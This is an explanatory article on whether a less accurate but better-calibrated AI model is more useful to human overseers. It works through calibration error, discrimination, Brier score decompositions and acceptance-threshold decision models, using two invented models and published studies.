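# Is a weaker but well-calibrated AI model more useful to its overseers?

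## What accuracy and calibration each give an overseer

An artificial intelligence (AI) model's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Its calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right, so a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Li and Steyvers (2025) observe in *Beyond Accuracy* that leaderboards and research papers have traditionally put accuracy first. But an overseer deciding whether to rely on a particular answer needs more than an accuracy figure, because 90% accuracy doesn't show which tenth of the answers is wrong. A less accurate model might therefore be more useful if its confidence shows where its errors lie and this benefit outweighs the lost accuracy.

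### The overseer's position

An overseer is the person or body that decides what to do with a model's output. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans with computer assistance and a review team in a bank. The model gives an answer with a confidence attached, and the overseer can accept the answer, spend time or money checking it, or override it with their own judgement.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, reduce the overseer's choice to two options: accept the model's recommendation with no further effort, or put in the effort to solve the task oneself. The model's accuracy therefore matters only when the overseer accepts its answer. If the overseer was going to redo the task anyway, it makes no difference whether the model was right.

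Human checking is also imperfect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer on a person's behalf. Participants who read the record of the agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display helped them find errors faster and raised their confidence, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. Because human attention is also limited, an overseer wants to focus it where the errors are. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with AI in regulated firms, treats the share of output that a person must still inspect as the commercially relevant quantity, ahead of accuracy. Reviewers start with the least confident answers, which they can't identify if the tool doesn't report its confidence.

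### Stated confidence and calibration

Stated confidence is the probability the model gives, as a number or in words, that its answer is right. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) uses three measures of a model's confidence: the probability the model assigns internally to its answer, a percentage it writes when asked, and the share of repeated attempts that end in the same answer. Ordinary users usually see only the written percentage. The three measures can disagree, so anyone who calls a model calibrated needs to specify which one they mean.

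The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Only a long run of 80% rain forecasts can show whether 80% was the right number, since any single day might stay dry even if it was. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. It rained on 8 of the 15 occasions (53%) when the forecaster put the chance of rain at 40 to 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

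A model is overconfident if its stated confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right, such as 95% confidence when 90% are right. It is underconfident if its stated confidence is lower than that share, such as 60% confidence when 80% are right.

The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute gap between stated confidence and observed success rate. Each confidence level counts in proportion to the number of answers it holds:

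ECE = Σ (answers at the level ÷ all answers) × |success rate − stated confidence|

Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence, of which 40 are right, and 50 answers at 60% confidence, of which 30 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 10 percentage points for the first group and zero for the second. Each group contains half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05. In practice, confidences take many values, so researchers group them into bins, and the choice of bins somewhat affects the result.

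A good ECE applies to a whole set of cases, but a particular overseer may see only some of them. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a multilingual system with an ECE of 0.045 across all its Portuguese cases and 0.312 in those about dates and times. Small groups inflate ECE, which explains some of the difference, but hardly all of it. An overseer who handled only the date and time cases would get poorly calibrated confidence from a system with a good overall score.

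### Why calibration is not discrimination

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Forecasters also call it resolution, and psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. A common measure is the AUC (area under the curve) of confidence, which is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as one half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means perfect separation.

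For example, if a model gives two right answers with confidences of 90% and 70%, and two wrong answers with confidences of 70% and 50%, there are four pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in three pairs and ties in the fourth. A tie counts as half, so the AUC is 3.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.88.

A model that is right 55% of the time and attaches 55% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Every pair of right and wrong answers is tied on confidence, so its AUC is 0.5. The overseer learns that barely more than half the answers are right, which may be enough to decide against using the model, but gets no help in choosing which answers to check. Because a model can get a perfect ECE with constant confidence, Silva Filho and colleagues recommend reporting ECE together with measures such as the Brier score, the average squared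 gap between stated probability and outcome.

The opposite failure, good discrimination with poor calibration, looks worse but is easier to repair. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a hypothetical person who answers 60% of general knowledge questions correctly, with 90% confidence in every right answer and 80% in every wrong one. This person's average confidence is 86%, which is badly overconfident, but the AUC is 1 because every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one. An overseer who took the confidence ratings at face value might accept every answer and be wrong four times in ten. An overseer with a record of past answers would learn that 90% means right and 80% means wrong, and would hardly need to check new answers.

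Replacing each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level is called recalibration. It needs a record of past cases that resemble the new ones, and it cannot create discrimination. The AUC depends only on the order in which confidence ranks the answers, so any recalibration that keeps this order leaves the AUC unchanged. Li and Steyvers note that better discrimination typically requires changes to the model's design or training.

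Grimbly gave seven openly available models a multiple-choice test in English and 16 African languages. Their average AUC was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. If a model answered the questions it was most confident about first, it could answer 7.6% of the African-language questions while keeping its error rate as low as in English. Recalibration lowered the ECE in the African languages but did not change that share.

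A low ECE can also hide large differences in discrimination. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three confidence signals with statistically indistinguishable ECEs (0.036 to 0.043), one of which had more than double the resolution of another. The pooled figures cover different questions for each signal, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.

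A model's discrimination can also vary with when it is asked for its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUC of 0.50 when asked before solving mathematics problems and 0.79 when asked afterwards.

AUC tends to rise with skill at the task itself, which complicates any comparison between a weak and a strong model. In Fleming and Lau's extreme case, someone who guesses on every question gets some right by chance, and no amount of self-knowledge could pick those answers out. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, therefore argue for measures that account for task difficulty when the aim is to compare models' self-assessment. For an overseer, if confidence fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, it makes little difference whether the cause is poor self-assessment or poor knowledge. Still, because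 AUC depends on skill, an overseer who wants a weaker model that is better at discrimination should look for one rather than expect it by default.

### Model S and Model W

Two invented models illustrate the trade-off. Model S, the stronger one, is right in 90% of cases and always states 95% confidence. Model W is right in 80% of cases. It states 98% confidence in 60% of cases and is right in 98% of those. In the other 40%, it states 53% confidence and is right 53% of the time. The counts over 1,000 cases are as follows.

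| Model | Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 95% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| W | 98% | 600 | 588 | 12 |
| W | 53% | 400 | 212 | 188 |

Model S is mildly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.05, and its AUC is 0.5. Recalibration would lower its stated confidence from 95% to 90% and bring the ECE to zero, but every answer would still have the same confidence.

Model W has an ECE of zero. Its AUC comes from pairing each of its 800 right answers with each of its 200 wrong ones, which gives 160,000 pairs. In 110,544 of them, the model gave the right answer 98% confidence and the wrong one 53%. Another 46,912 are ties and count half, so the total is 134,000 out of 160,000, an AUC of about 0.84. That is close to the 0.82 that Grimbly measured in English and within the 0.80 to 0.96 range that *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found in the systems it audited. The perfect calibration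 and the two confidence levels are simplifications. Real models spread their confidence over many values and are miscalibrated at most of them.

### Three uses of a model

How much an overseer gains from confidence depends on the job the model does.

Some models act without human supervision, such as the self-driving cars that Servajean and Servajean give as an example. The overseer decides in advance whether to put the system into service and within what limits. After that, every answer takes effect and nobody reads the confidence, so accuracy is the main concern. Bansal and colleagues point out that developers who aim only for the most accurate system implicitly assume this use. Confidence is still useful if the system can stop or choose a safer course when it is unsure.

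More often the model advises a person, who makes every final decision. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls this the dominant way of deploying predictive AI alongside human experts, and says its weakness is that the person has to tell good advice from bad. Stated confidence can help, but the person still has to judge how to use it, and may ignore the number, misread it or trust it too much. The person may also know things the model does not. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who has cared for a patient for years. It also cites user studies in which better calibrated confidence did not lead to better decisions.

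In the remaining use, the model's confidence determines which cases a person sees. Online platforms commonly moderate content this way, with a model handling obviously prohibited posts and people judging the ambiguous ones. *BatteryLake* (2026) describes a system for collecting data on ageing batteries that accepts its own decisions at or above a chosen confidence and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Two figures describe this arrangement: the share of decisions that skip review and the error rate among them.

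Discrimination matters most here, because the rule depends only on how the model's confidence ranks the cases. Calibration makes it easier to choose the cut-off in advance. With Model W, any cut-off between its two confidence levels sends 400 cases in 1,000 to a person, and the 12 errors among the cases at 98% go unreviewed. With Model S, any cut-off sends either every case or none.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from using confidence to choose between a model's answer and a human's, partly because confidence discriminated poorly between right and wrong answers. They collected answers from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and from more than 420 members of the public on questions of knowledge, factuality, long-document reading and deception detection. They then recalibrated the confidence of both and used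 it to choose which answer to keep. The best rule reached 69.3% accuracy, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference too small for the study to detect reliably. On the deception tasks, the AUC of the model's confidence was about 0.50, roughly chance. There was also little room for improvement, because the model was wrong and the human answer right on only 8.9% of items. Specialists might have done better than these lay participants.

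### What each kind of evidence can show

Evidence on whether a weaker, better calibrated model serves its overseers better comes from several fields, and none settles the question alone. Scoring rule theory gives the value of a set of probabilities to someone who acts on them correctly, but doesn't establish whether people do. Decision models add the burden of checking and the harm from errors, and can show that a less accurate model sometimes gives better results, but they assume an idealized overseer. Bansal and colleagues assume a rational user who takes the model's confidence as accurate, and Li and Steyvers acknowledge that their ideal observer gives an upper bound on what real people achieve. Experiments with human participants test how much of that gain remains in practice, but they usually involve short sessions on tasks with known answers, so their results may not apply well to a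 professional ten months into a job. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice where one would otherwise have been right, is relevant to what happens to checking when a machine is nearly always correct. Measurements of current models can show whether anything like Model W is available, though a good AUC on a benchmark doesn't prove that an overseer will use the model well. Official rules show what regulators expect of overseers and developers, but not whether meeting those expectations improves decisions.

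## What scoring rule theory says calibration is worth

A model that attaches a confidence to its answer is forecasting whether the answer is correct, much as a weather forecaster gives a chance of rain. Statisticians judge such forecasts mainly with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. An overseer can use a scoring rule to separate the error that better calibration would remove from the error that would remain.

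### Proper scoring rules and the Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, for weather forecasts in 1950. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry.

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but states p. The expected score is

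q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The choice of p doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q, so the forecaster does best by being honest. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one. The plain gap, without the square, is not proper. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 80% expects an average gap of 0.32 from saying 80% and only 0.20 from saying 100%, which encourages overconfidence.

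*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) explains that if someone treats each forecast as true and picks the best action for it, the resulting payoff is a proper scoring rule. Conversely, every proper scoring rule is the payoff from some decision. An overseer's decision usually depends on an acceptance threshold, the confidence above which accepting an answer is worth more than checking it. With a threshold of 90%, the overseer checks an answer whether its confidence is 60% or 80%, so the payoff is the same for both. The overseer's payoff is therefore a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one.

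### How the Brier score splits

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting days into groups that get the same forecast and choosing the number for each group. The Brier score splits into one part for the sorting and one for the numbers.

Take all the days with forecast c, and let r be the share of them on which it rained. For a day with outcome a, the error c − a equals (c − r) + (r − a). Squaring it gives (c − r)² + (r − a)² + 2(c − r)(r − a). The last term averages to zero over the group, because r is the average of a. The average of (r − a)² is r(1 − r), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with frequency r. The average squared error in the group is therefore

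(c − r)² + r(1 − r)

Averaging over all groups, in proportion to their size, gives

Brier score = K + R

K, the calibration score, is the average of (c − r)². It resembles the ECE but squares the gaps. R, the refinement score, is the average of r(1 − r). It is zero if each group contains only rainy days or only dry ones, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if every group is half rainy days and half dry ones.

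Foster and Hart illustrate the split with a place where it rains on every odd day and never on even days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on odd days and 0% on even days, another gives 50% every day, and a third gives 75% on odd days and 25% on even days.

| Odd days (rain) | Even days (dry) | K | R | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
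| 75% | 25% | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |

If it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 100% before every rainy day and 0% before every dry day is perfectly calibrated. So is one who knows only how often it rains and says 50% every day. A third forecaster, who says 75% before every rainy day and 25% before every dry day, is miscalibrated by 25 percentage points every day, but separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly and so has a much better Brier score than the one who always says 50%.

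Foster and Hart conclude that calibration alone does not show expertise. They rely partly on a 1998 proof by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can guarantee calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does, using only past forecasts and outcomes. The method has to include some randomness, because otherwise the weather could happen to be dry every time the forecast chance of rain was above 50% and wet every other time.

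Knowledge of the weather lowers R instead. In another of Foster and Hart's examples, rain usually comes in spells of exactly two days. A forecaster who has noticed this can identify days when rain is 90% likely. The variance on those days is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, well below the 0.25 of a coin toss. Foster and Hart therefore recommend judging experts by the Brier score, though they still consider calibration useful.

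### What recalibration can repair

A user can reduce K more easily than R. Recalibration replaces each forecast with the frequency observed on the days that received that forecast, which brings K to zero on the past record. R stays the same because the groups still contain the same days, so the Brier score falls by exactly K.

After a few days, anyone could turn the forecasts of 75% and 25% into perfect ones by checking which outcome followed each. The same correction wouldn't improve a constant forecast of 50%, because 50% already matches how often the event happens. Overseers can therefore often use past outcomes to correct a strong but miscalibrated model, but not to make an uninformative one informative.

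The correction also works without hindsight. Foster and Hart replace each new forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. They prove that, after t days with n possible forecast levels, the corrected Brier score exceeds the original R by at most n(ln t + 1)/t. With ten levels, this bound is about 0.08 after 1,000 days and 0.01 after 10,000.

This guarantee holds for any sequence of weather, but the corrected forecasts can meet it and still be of little use. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain equally often in each of two years, and it rains after 90% of those forecasts in the first year and 10% in the second. The frequency over both years is 50%, so that group of forecasts adds as much to R as a coin toss would.

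Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, measure the error that recalibration can't remove. In their example, half of all cases have a 90% chance of a positive outcome and half have a 10% chance, but the model assigns 50% to every case. It is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of this, 0.09 comes from randomness that nobody could predict from the available facts. The other 0.16 comes from treating the two kinds of case alike, and removing it requires a different score or a different model.

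A model's internal activity may already contain a better confidence score than the one the model writes down. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares the written confidence of reasoning models with the output of a probe, a small classifier that reads this internal activity. The written confidence was too high and separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. The probe's output had almost no calibration error and separated them better. If a model always states 95% confidence, its developer might therefore be able to replace that number with a more informative one, even if an overseer who sees only the 95% can't.

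To recalibrate a model, someone must first find out which of its past answers were right. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado advise fitting the correction on cases that the developer didn't use for training, since the training cases can make calibration look better than it is. Overseers who check only low-confidence answers learn nothing about how often the high-confidence answers are right, so they need to check a sample of those as well.

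*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on AI models that grade other models' output, explains when a correction can carry over to new material. Reweighting the old cases can work if the mix of cases changes but the chance of a right answer for each kind of case stays the same, and if the old data cover every kind. If those chances change, the old labels are no longer a reliable guide.

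The problem can be large. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tests probes that predict whether a video model has seen enough of a clip to answer a question. Their expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.14 on familiar material, but one probe's reached 0.81 on an outside benchmark. That probe was right 14% of the time with its old threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen for the new benchmark. Its scores were still informative, but finding the right threshold required labels from the new benchmark.

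Recalibrating a model for a new setting can take little labelled data if its confidence still ranks cases well there. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Li and Yang in which 50 labelled examples from the new setting were enough to recover most of the calibration. But *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUC of about 0.5 when biomedical questions became much harder than those in the original setting. No correction to the confidence scores could help there, because high confidence no longer went with right answers. An overseer who moves a model to new work should therefore check whether its confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones before spending much effort on its calibration.

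### When every decision-maker prefers the same forecaster

Once recalibration has removed K, two forecasters differ only in how well they sort cases. Sometimes this comparison has the same result for everyone who uses the forecasts. In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) call calibrated forecaster A at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if someone could imitate B's forecasts by adding random noise to A's.

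Suppose it rains on half of all days, and two forecasters are both calibrated. A says 90% on half of the days and 10% on the rest, while B says either 70% or 30%. Someone with only A's forecasts could imitate B by picking a random quarter of them, switching each 90% to 10% and each 10% to 90%, and then relabeling every 90% in the full set as 70% and every 10% as 30%. It would then rain on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of the days marked 70%, as it does with B. Since B's forecasts are statistically the same as a noisy copy of A's, nobody who can consult only one forecaster would do better with B.

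For calibrated forecasters, this relation is the same as sufficiency, which the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s to compare experiments. If forecaster A is sufficient for forecaster B, every decision-maker who responds correctly to the forecasts does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their payoffs.

Tasche (2021), in *Calibrating sufficiently*, expresses this in terms of decision thresholds. At threshold t, a missed event has weight 1 − t and a false alarm has weight t. If A is sufficient for B, then A's average loss is no higher than B's at any threshold. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gives a way to compare forecasters after a limited number of cases. His method covers every simple choice between two actions and every proper scoring rule. He also warns that the best way to judge who forecast better in the past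 may not be the best way to predict who will forecast better in future.

Many pairs have no such ranking. A and forecaster C are one example. C is also calibrated, and says 100% on a quarter of the days, 0% on another quarter and 50% on the rest. A concert organiser who moves indoors whenever rain is more likely than not would be wrong on 10% of days with A. With C, the organiser would be wrong on half of the 50% days and never on the others, or 25% of days overall, so this organiser should prefer A.

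Another organiser finds moving so expensive that it is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is at least 95%. A never gives a forecast that high, so the organiser would never move and would gain nothing from consulting it. This organiser should prefer C, which would identify half of the rainy days with no false alarms.

A has the better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.125. The Brier score is twice the even average of Tasche's losses over all thresholds, so it applies to a user who might have any threshold. Other strictly proper rules give more weight to some thresholds than to others. DeGroot and Fienberg show that all strictly proper rules rank two forecasters the same way when one is more refined than the other. The rules can rank pairs like A and C differently.

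A better forecaster also doesn't necessarily make a worse one redundant. DeGroot and Fienberg note that A can be sufficient for B without being sufficient for A and B together. If A and B make their errors independently, it rains on about 95% of the days when A says 90% and B says 70%, but on only 79% of the days when A says 90% and B says 30%. B is therefore useful as a second opinion, if the user combines the forecasts properly. Averaging 90% and 70% would give 80%, which is much too low.

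### What miscalibration costs a decision-maker

The ECE measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies, but a wrong probability does harm only if it changes what someone does. Hu and Wu therefore propose the Calibration Decision Loss (CDL), which is based on how much more a person who takes each forecast at face value would earn per case if the forecasts were recalibrated. The CDL is the largest such gain over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

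In the paper's main example, half of the forecasts are 40% and half are 60%, but the event happens 20% of the time after a 40% forecast and 80% of the time after a 60% forecast. Every forecast is off by 20 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.2. If the event is rain, someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is at least 50% loses nothing from these errors, because the forecast and the true rate are always on the same side of 50%.

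With a threshold of 70%, the same forecasts do cause a loss. Suppose acting gains 3 points if the event happens and loses 7 if it doesn't, while doing nothing gives 0, so that acting is worthwhile only when the probability is above 70%. The user sees 60% and does nothing, although the true rate is 80% and acting would gain an average of 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 7 = 1 point per case. On Hu and Wu's scale, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the average loss is about 0.14 per case with a 60% forecast, or 0.07 per case overall. For a choice between two actions, the overall loss is largest, at about 0.17 per case, when the threshold is just above 60% or just below 40%.

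Hu and Wu prove that the CDL always lies within these limits:

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE

The gap between the limits is wide because the harm depends on where the errors fall. If 10,000 forecasts are spread evenly over 100 levels and each is one percentage point too high, the ECE is 0.01, but the CDL is at most 0.0008, because for any one threshold only forecasts at the nearest levels can lead to a wrong action.

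*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives an example at the other extreme. A forecaster gives a 50.01% chance of rain on half of the days, when it never rains, and a 49.99% chance on the other half, when it always rains. The ECE is about 0.5. Someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% is wrong every day, and recalibration would make them right every day. If a right decision is worth 1 more than a wrong one, they gain 1 per day, about twice the ECE.

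Model S always reports 95% confidence but is right in 90% of cases. This miscalibration affects only overseers whose threshold is between 90% and 95%, who accept every answer when they should check every answer. Whether the model reported 95% or 90%, an overseer with a threshold of 80% would accept every answer and one with a threshold of 97% would check every answer.

The CDL measured on a finite sample can be too high. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are all slightly different and lie between one third and two thirds. Each forecast occurs only once in the sample, so with hindsight one could replace each with its actual outcome. The measured CDL is therefore at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true value is zero. Rounding the forecasts into groups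 before acting on them avoids the problem, because the user sees many outcomes for each group. The refinement score, R, has a similar weakness, since it is zero for any forecaster whose forecasts never repeat, even an ignorant one.

The CDL compares a model only with a recalibrated version of itself. The forecaster who says 50% every day has a CDL of zero, and so does the perfect forecaster. A low CDL therefore means only that an overseer can safely take the model's stated confidence at face value.

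### The Brier scores of Model S and Model W

For models S and W, the event to forecast is "the model's answer is right". The scores, with one confidence level for S and two for W, are

S: (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.0025 + 0.0900 = 0.0925

W: 0 + (0.6 × 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.53 × 0.47) = 0 + 0.1114 = 0.1114

Model S has the better score, even though it is miscalibrated and its confidence never varies, because accuracy affects R. If a model's confidence does not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, R is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 at 90% accuracy and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 at 80%. Tasche calls this starting value "uncertainty" and the reduction achieved by sorting the cases "resolution". Model W's resolution is 0.0486, about 30% of its starting value of 0.16, while Model S's is zero.

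*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) warns that accuracy distorts comparisons of models' Brier scores and ECEs. If two models state 95% confidence in every answer, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 80%, their Brier scores are 0.0925 and 0.1825. The whole difference comes from accuracy, since their confidence is identical. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* accordingly treats the uncertainty term as comparable only for the same model on the same dataset.

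Ranking S and W by these scores also has a more basic problem. Two weather forecasters predict the same rain, but each model predicts whether its own answer is correct, and one can be right where the other is wrong. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and always states 25% confidence has a Brier score of 0.1875, which *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses as its baseline. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% scores 0.25, which is worse, even though it gives twice as many right answers. A model that gave only wrong answers, all with 0% confidence, would have a perfect score of zero.

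*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models with a reward that combines correctness and the Brier score, and considers the worry that a model might learn to give answers that are surely wrong just to be well calibrated. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in confidence. A calibrated model with a chance p of being right can then expect p − p(1 − p) = p². That rises with p, so the model gains nothing by deliberately answering wrongly. The equal weighting of correctness and confidence was chosen for training, however, and may not match the effort an overseer spends on checking or the harm done by undetected errors.

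Yes-or-no questions are a partial exception. A 95% confidence in "no" is the same as a 5% probability of "yes", so both models' confidences can be restated as forecasts of the same event without changing their Brier scores. The comparison between S and W is then fair on average over all thresholds. But a recalibrated Model S resembles forecaster A, with a steady 90%, and Model W resembles forecaster C, with some answers near certainty and many near 50%. Neither is more refined than the other, so the choice still depends on the overseer's threshold.

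## Decision models: when a less accurate model gives better results

A decision model, unlike a scoring rule, assigns values to the effort of checking and the harm from mistakes. Either a stronger or a weaker AI model can give better results, depending on those values.

### The acceptance threshold

Bansal and colleagues give a right decision a value of 1 and a wrong one a value of −β, where the penalty β is at least 1. They assume that accepting the model's answer takes no time or effort. Checking it means solving the task oneself, which leads to a right decision with probability a and subtracts λ from the decision's value for the time and effort spent.

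| | Right decision | Wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Check | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

If an answer is right with probability p, the average payoff from accepting it is

p − (1 − p)β = (1 + β)p − β

The average payoff from checking is

a − (1 − a)β − λ = (1 + β)a − β − λ

The overseer should accept if the payoff from accepting is at least as large. Cancelling −β on both sides and dividing by 1 + β gives

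p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. If the overseer never makes a mistake when checking (a = 1) and a check uses up half the value of a right decision (λ = 0.5), the threshold is 75% when β = 1 and 95% when β = 9. The threshold falls when checking uses up more value or the overseer is less reliable. With β = 1 and λ still at 0.5, an overseer who is right only 80% of the time should accept any answer with at least a 55% chance of being right.

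The overseer doesn't see p, only the stated confidence, so the rule works as intended if the model is calibrated.

### What Model S and Model W are worth

An overseer with a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1 accepts everything from Model S and gets 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 per case. With Model W, the overseer accepts the 60% of cases that have 98% confidence, which adds 0.6 × (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.576, and checks the other 40%, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The total is 0.776, so the stronger model is slightly better. The overseer accepts 88 fewer errors per 1,000 cases with Model W, which adds 0.176 per case, but the 400 extra checks subtract 0.20.

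Heavier penalties reverse the order. As long as the overseer accepts all of S's answers and W's confident ones, the payoffs are

S: 0.9 − 0.1β

W: 0.788 − 0.012β

These are equal when β = 0.112 ÷ 0.088, or about 1.27. Above that, W is better. The table compares W with S when the overseer believes S's stated 95% and when the overseer knows from past results that S is right 90% of the time.

| Penalty β | Threshold | S, overseer believes 95% | S, overseer knows 90% | W |
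|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| 2 | 83% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.764 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.740 |
| 9 | 95% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.680 |
| 24 | 98% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |

At β = 9, S's stated confidence is exactly at the threshold. An overseer who believes it accepts every answer, and the penalties for the 10% that are wrong cancel the benefit of the 90% that are right. An overseer who knows the true figure checks everything and gets 0.50. Recalibration therefore prevents a loss of 0.50, but the overseer still does no better than they would without a model. W's remaining advantage of 0.18 comes from its discrimination. This advantage depends on the overseer believing W's confident answers, and would disappear if W stated only 70% confidence in them.

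Once β reaches 24, even 98% confidence is not enough to make accepting better than checking, and the choice of model no longer matters.

Model W's accuracy on answers below the confidence threshold does not affect its payoffs here. If it got all 400 of these answers wrong, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 58.8%, but its payoffs would stay the same because the overseer would still check those cases.

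W's advantage depends on how reliable checking is and how much it costs. With β = 9, W beats a recalibrated S only if the overseer is right more than 83% of the time when checking. With β = 1 and a perfect overseer, W is better if a check costs between 0.04 and 0.44. Above that range W requires too many checks, and below it the overseer should check everything from either model.

### Bansal and colleagues' tests on real data

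Invented models can have any convenient combination of accuracy and confidence. Bansal and colleagues tested whether training could produce a better teammate on real data. They trained some classifiers in the standard way, with a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities, and others to maximize the team's expected payoff. They used the same values as above (a = 1, λ = 0.5, β = 1), so a person working without a model would get a payoff of 0.5.

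The four real datasets covered credit lending in Germany, credit risk scores from FICO, repeat offending, and deaths in hospital. The researchers used a linear classifier and a small neural network on each, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. The table shows how the results changed when they trained the models for team payoff.

| Dataset | Classifier | Standard accuracy | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in realised utility |
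|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Linear | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| FICO | Neural | 0.725 | −0.244 | +0.028 | −0.074 |
| German credit | Linear | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| German credit | Neural | 0.752 | −0.036 | −0.027 | −0.056 |
| Hospital deaths | Linear | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Hospital deaths | Neural | 0.881 | −0.001 | +0.049 | −0.029 |
| Repeat offending | Linear | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
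| Repeat offending | Neural | 0.674 | −0.168 | +0.033 | −0.021 |

Expected utility rose in six of the eight comparisons, but realised utility, which applies the payoffs to the actual outcomes, fell in all eight. The less accurate classifiers were therefore worse teammates on real data by the measure an overseer would care about most.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflict to a known problem in machine learning, in which improving the quantity used for training doesn't improve the one used for evaluation. Failure to find the best classifier wasn't the only cause, because the conflict remained when they reduced the data to two features and searched exhaustively.

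The way they calculate expected utility explains at least part of this result. For an accepted answer, they treat the model's confidence in the true outcome as the chance that the decision was right. With β = 1, a right answer at 80% confidence counts as 0.6, although its actual payoff is 1, and a wrong one counts as −0.6 instead of −1. If 80% of such answers are right, their average expected utility is 0.36, while their actual average payoff is 0.60. Checking gives 0.50, so the measure favours checking even though accepting has the higher average payoff. Like the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the measure is not a proper scoring rule, because the model can improve its score by reporting 100% confidence instead of 80%.

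This fits the FICO results. The retrained classifiers learned to make uncertain predictions on every case, so the person would solve everything alone and get a utility of 0.5. The standard linear classifier had an expected utility of 0.487, which made it look worse than using no model, but its realised utility was 0.575, so it was helping.

On a synthetic dataset that the researchers built to illustrate their argument, the linear classifier's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 69.3%, while realised utility rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On the two-feature versions of the real datasets, a direct search for the highest realised utility gained only 0.005 for hospital deaths and 0.007 for repeat offending, and lost slightly on both credit datasets. Giving up accuracy can therefore help a team, but these tests give little evidence that it helps on real data.

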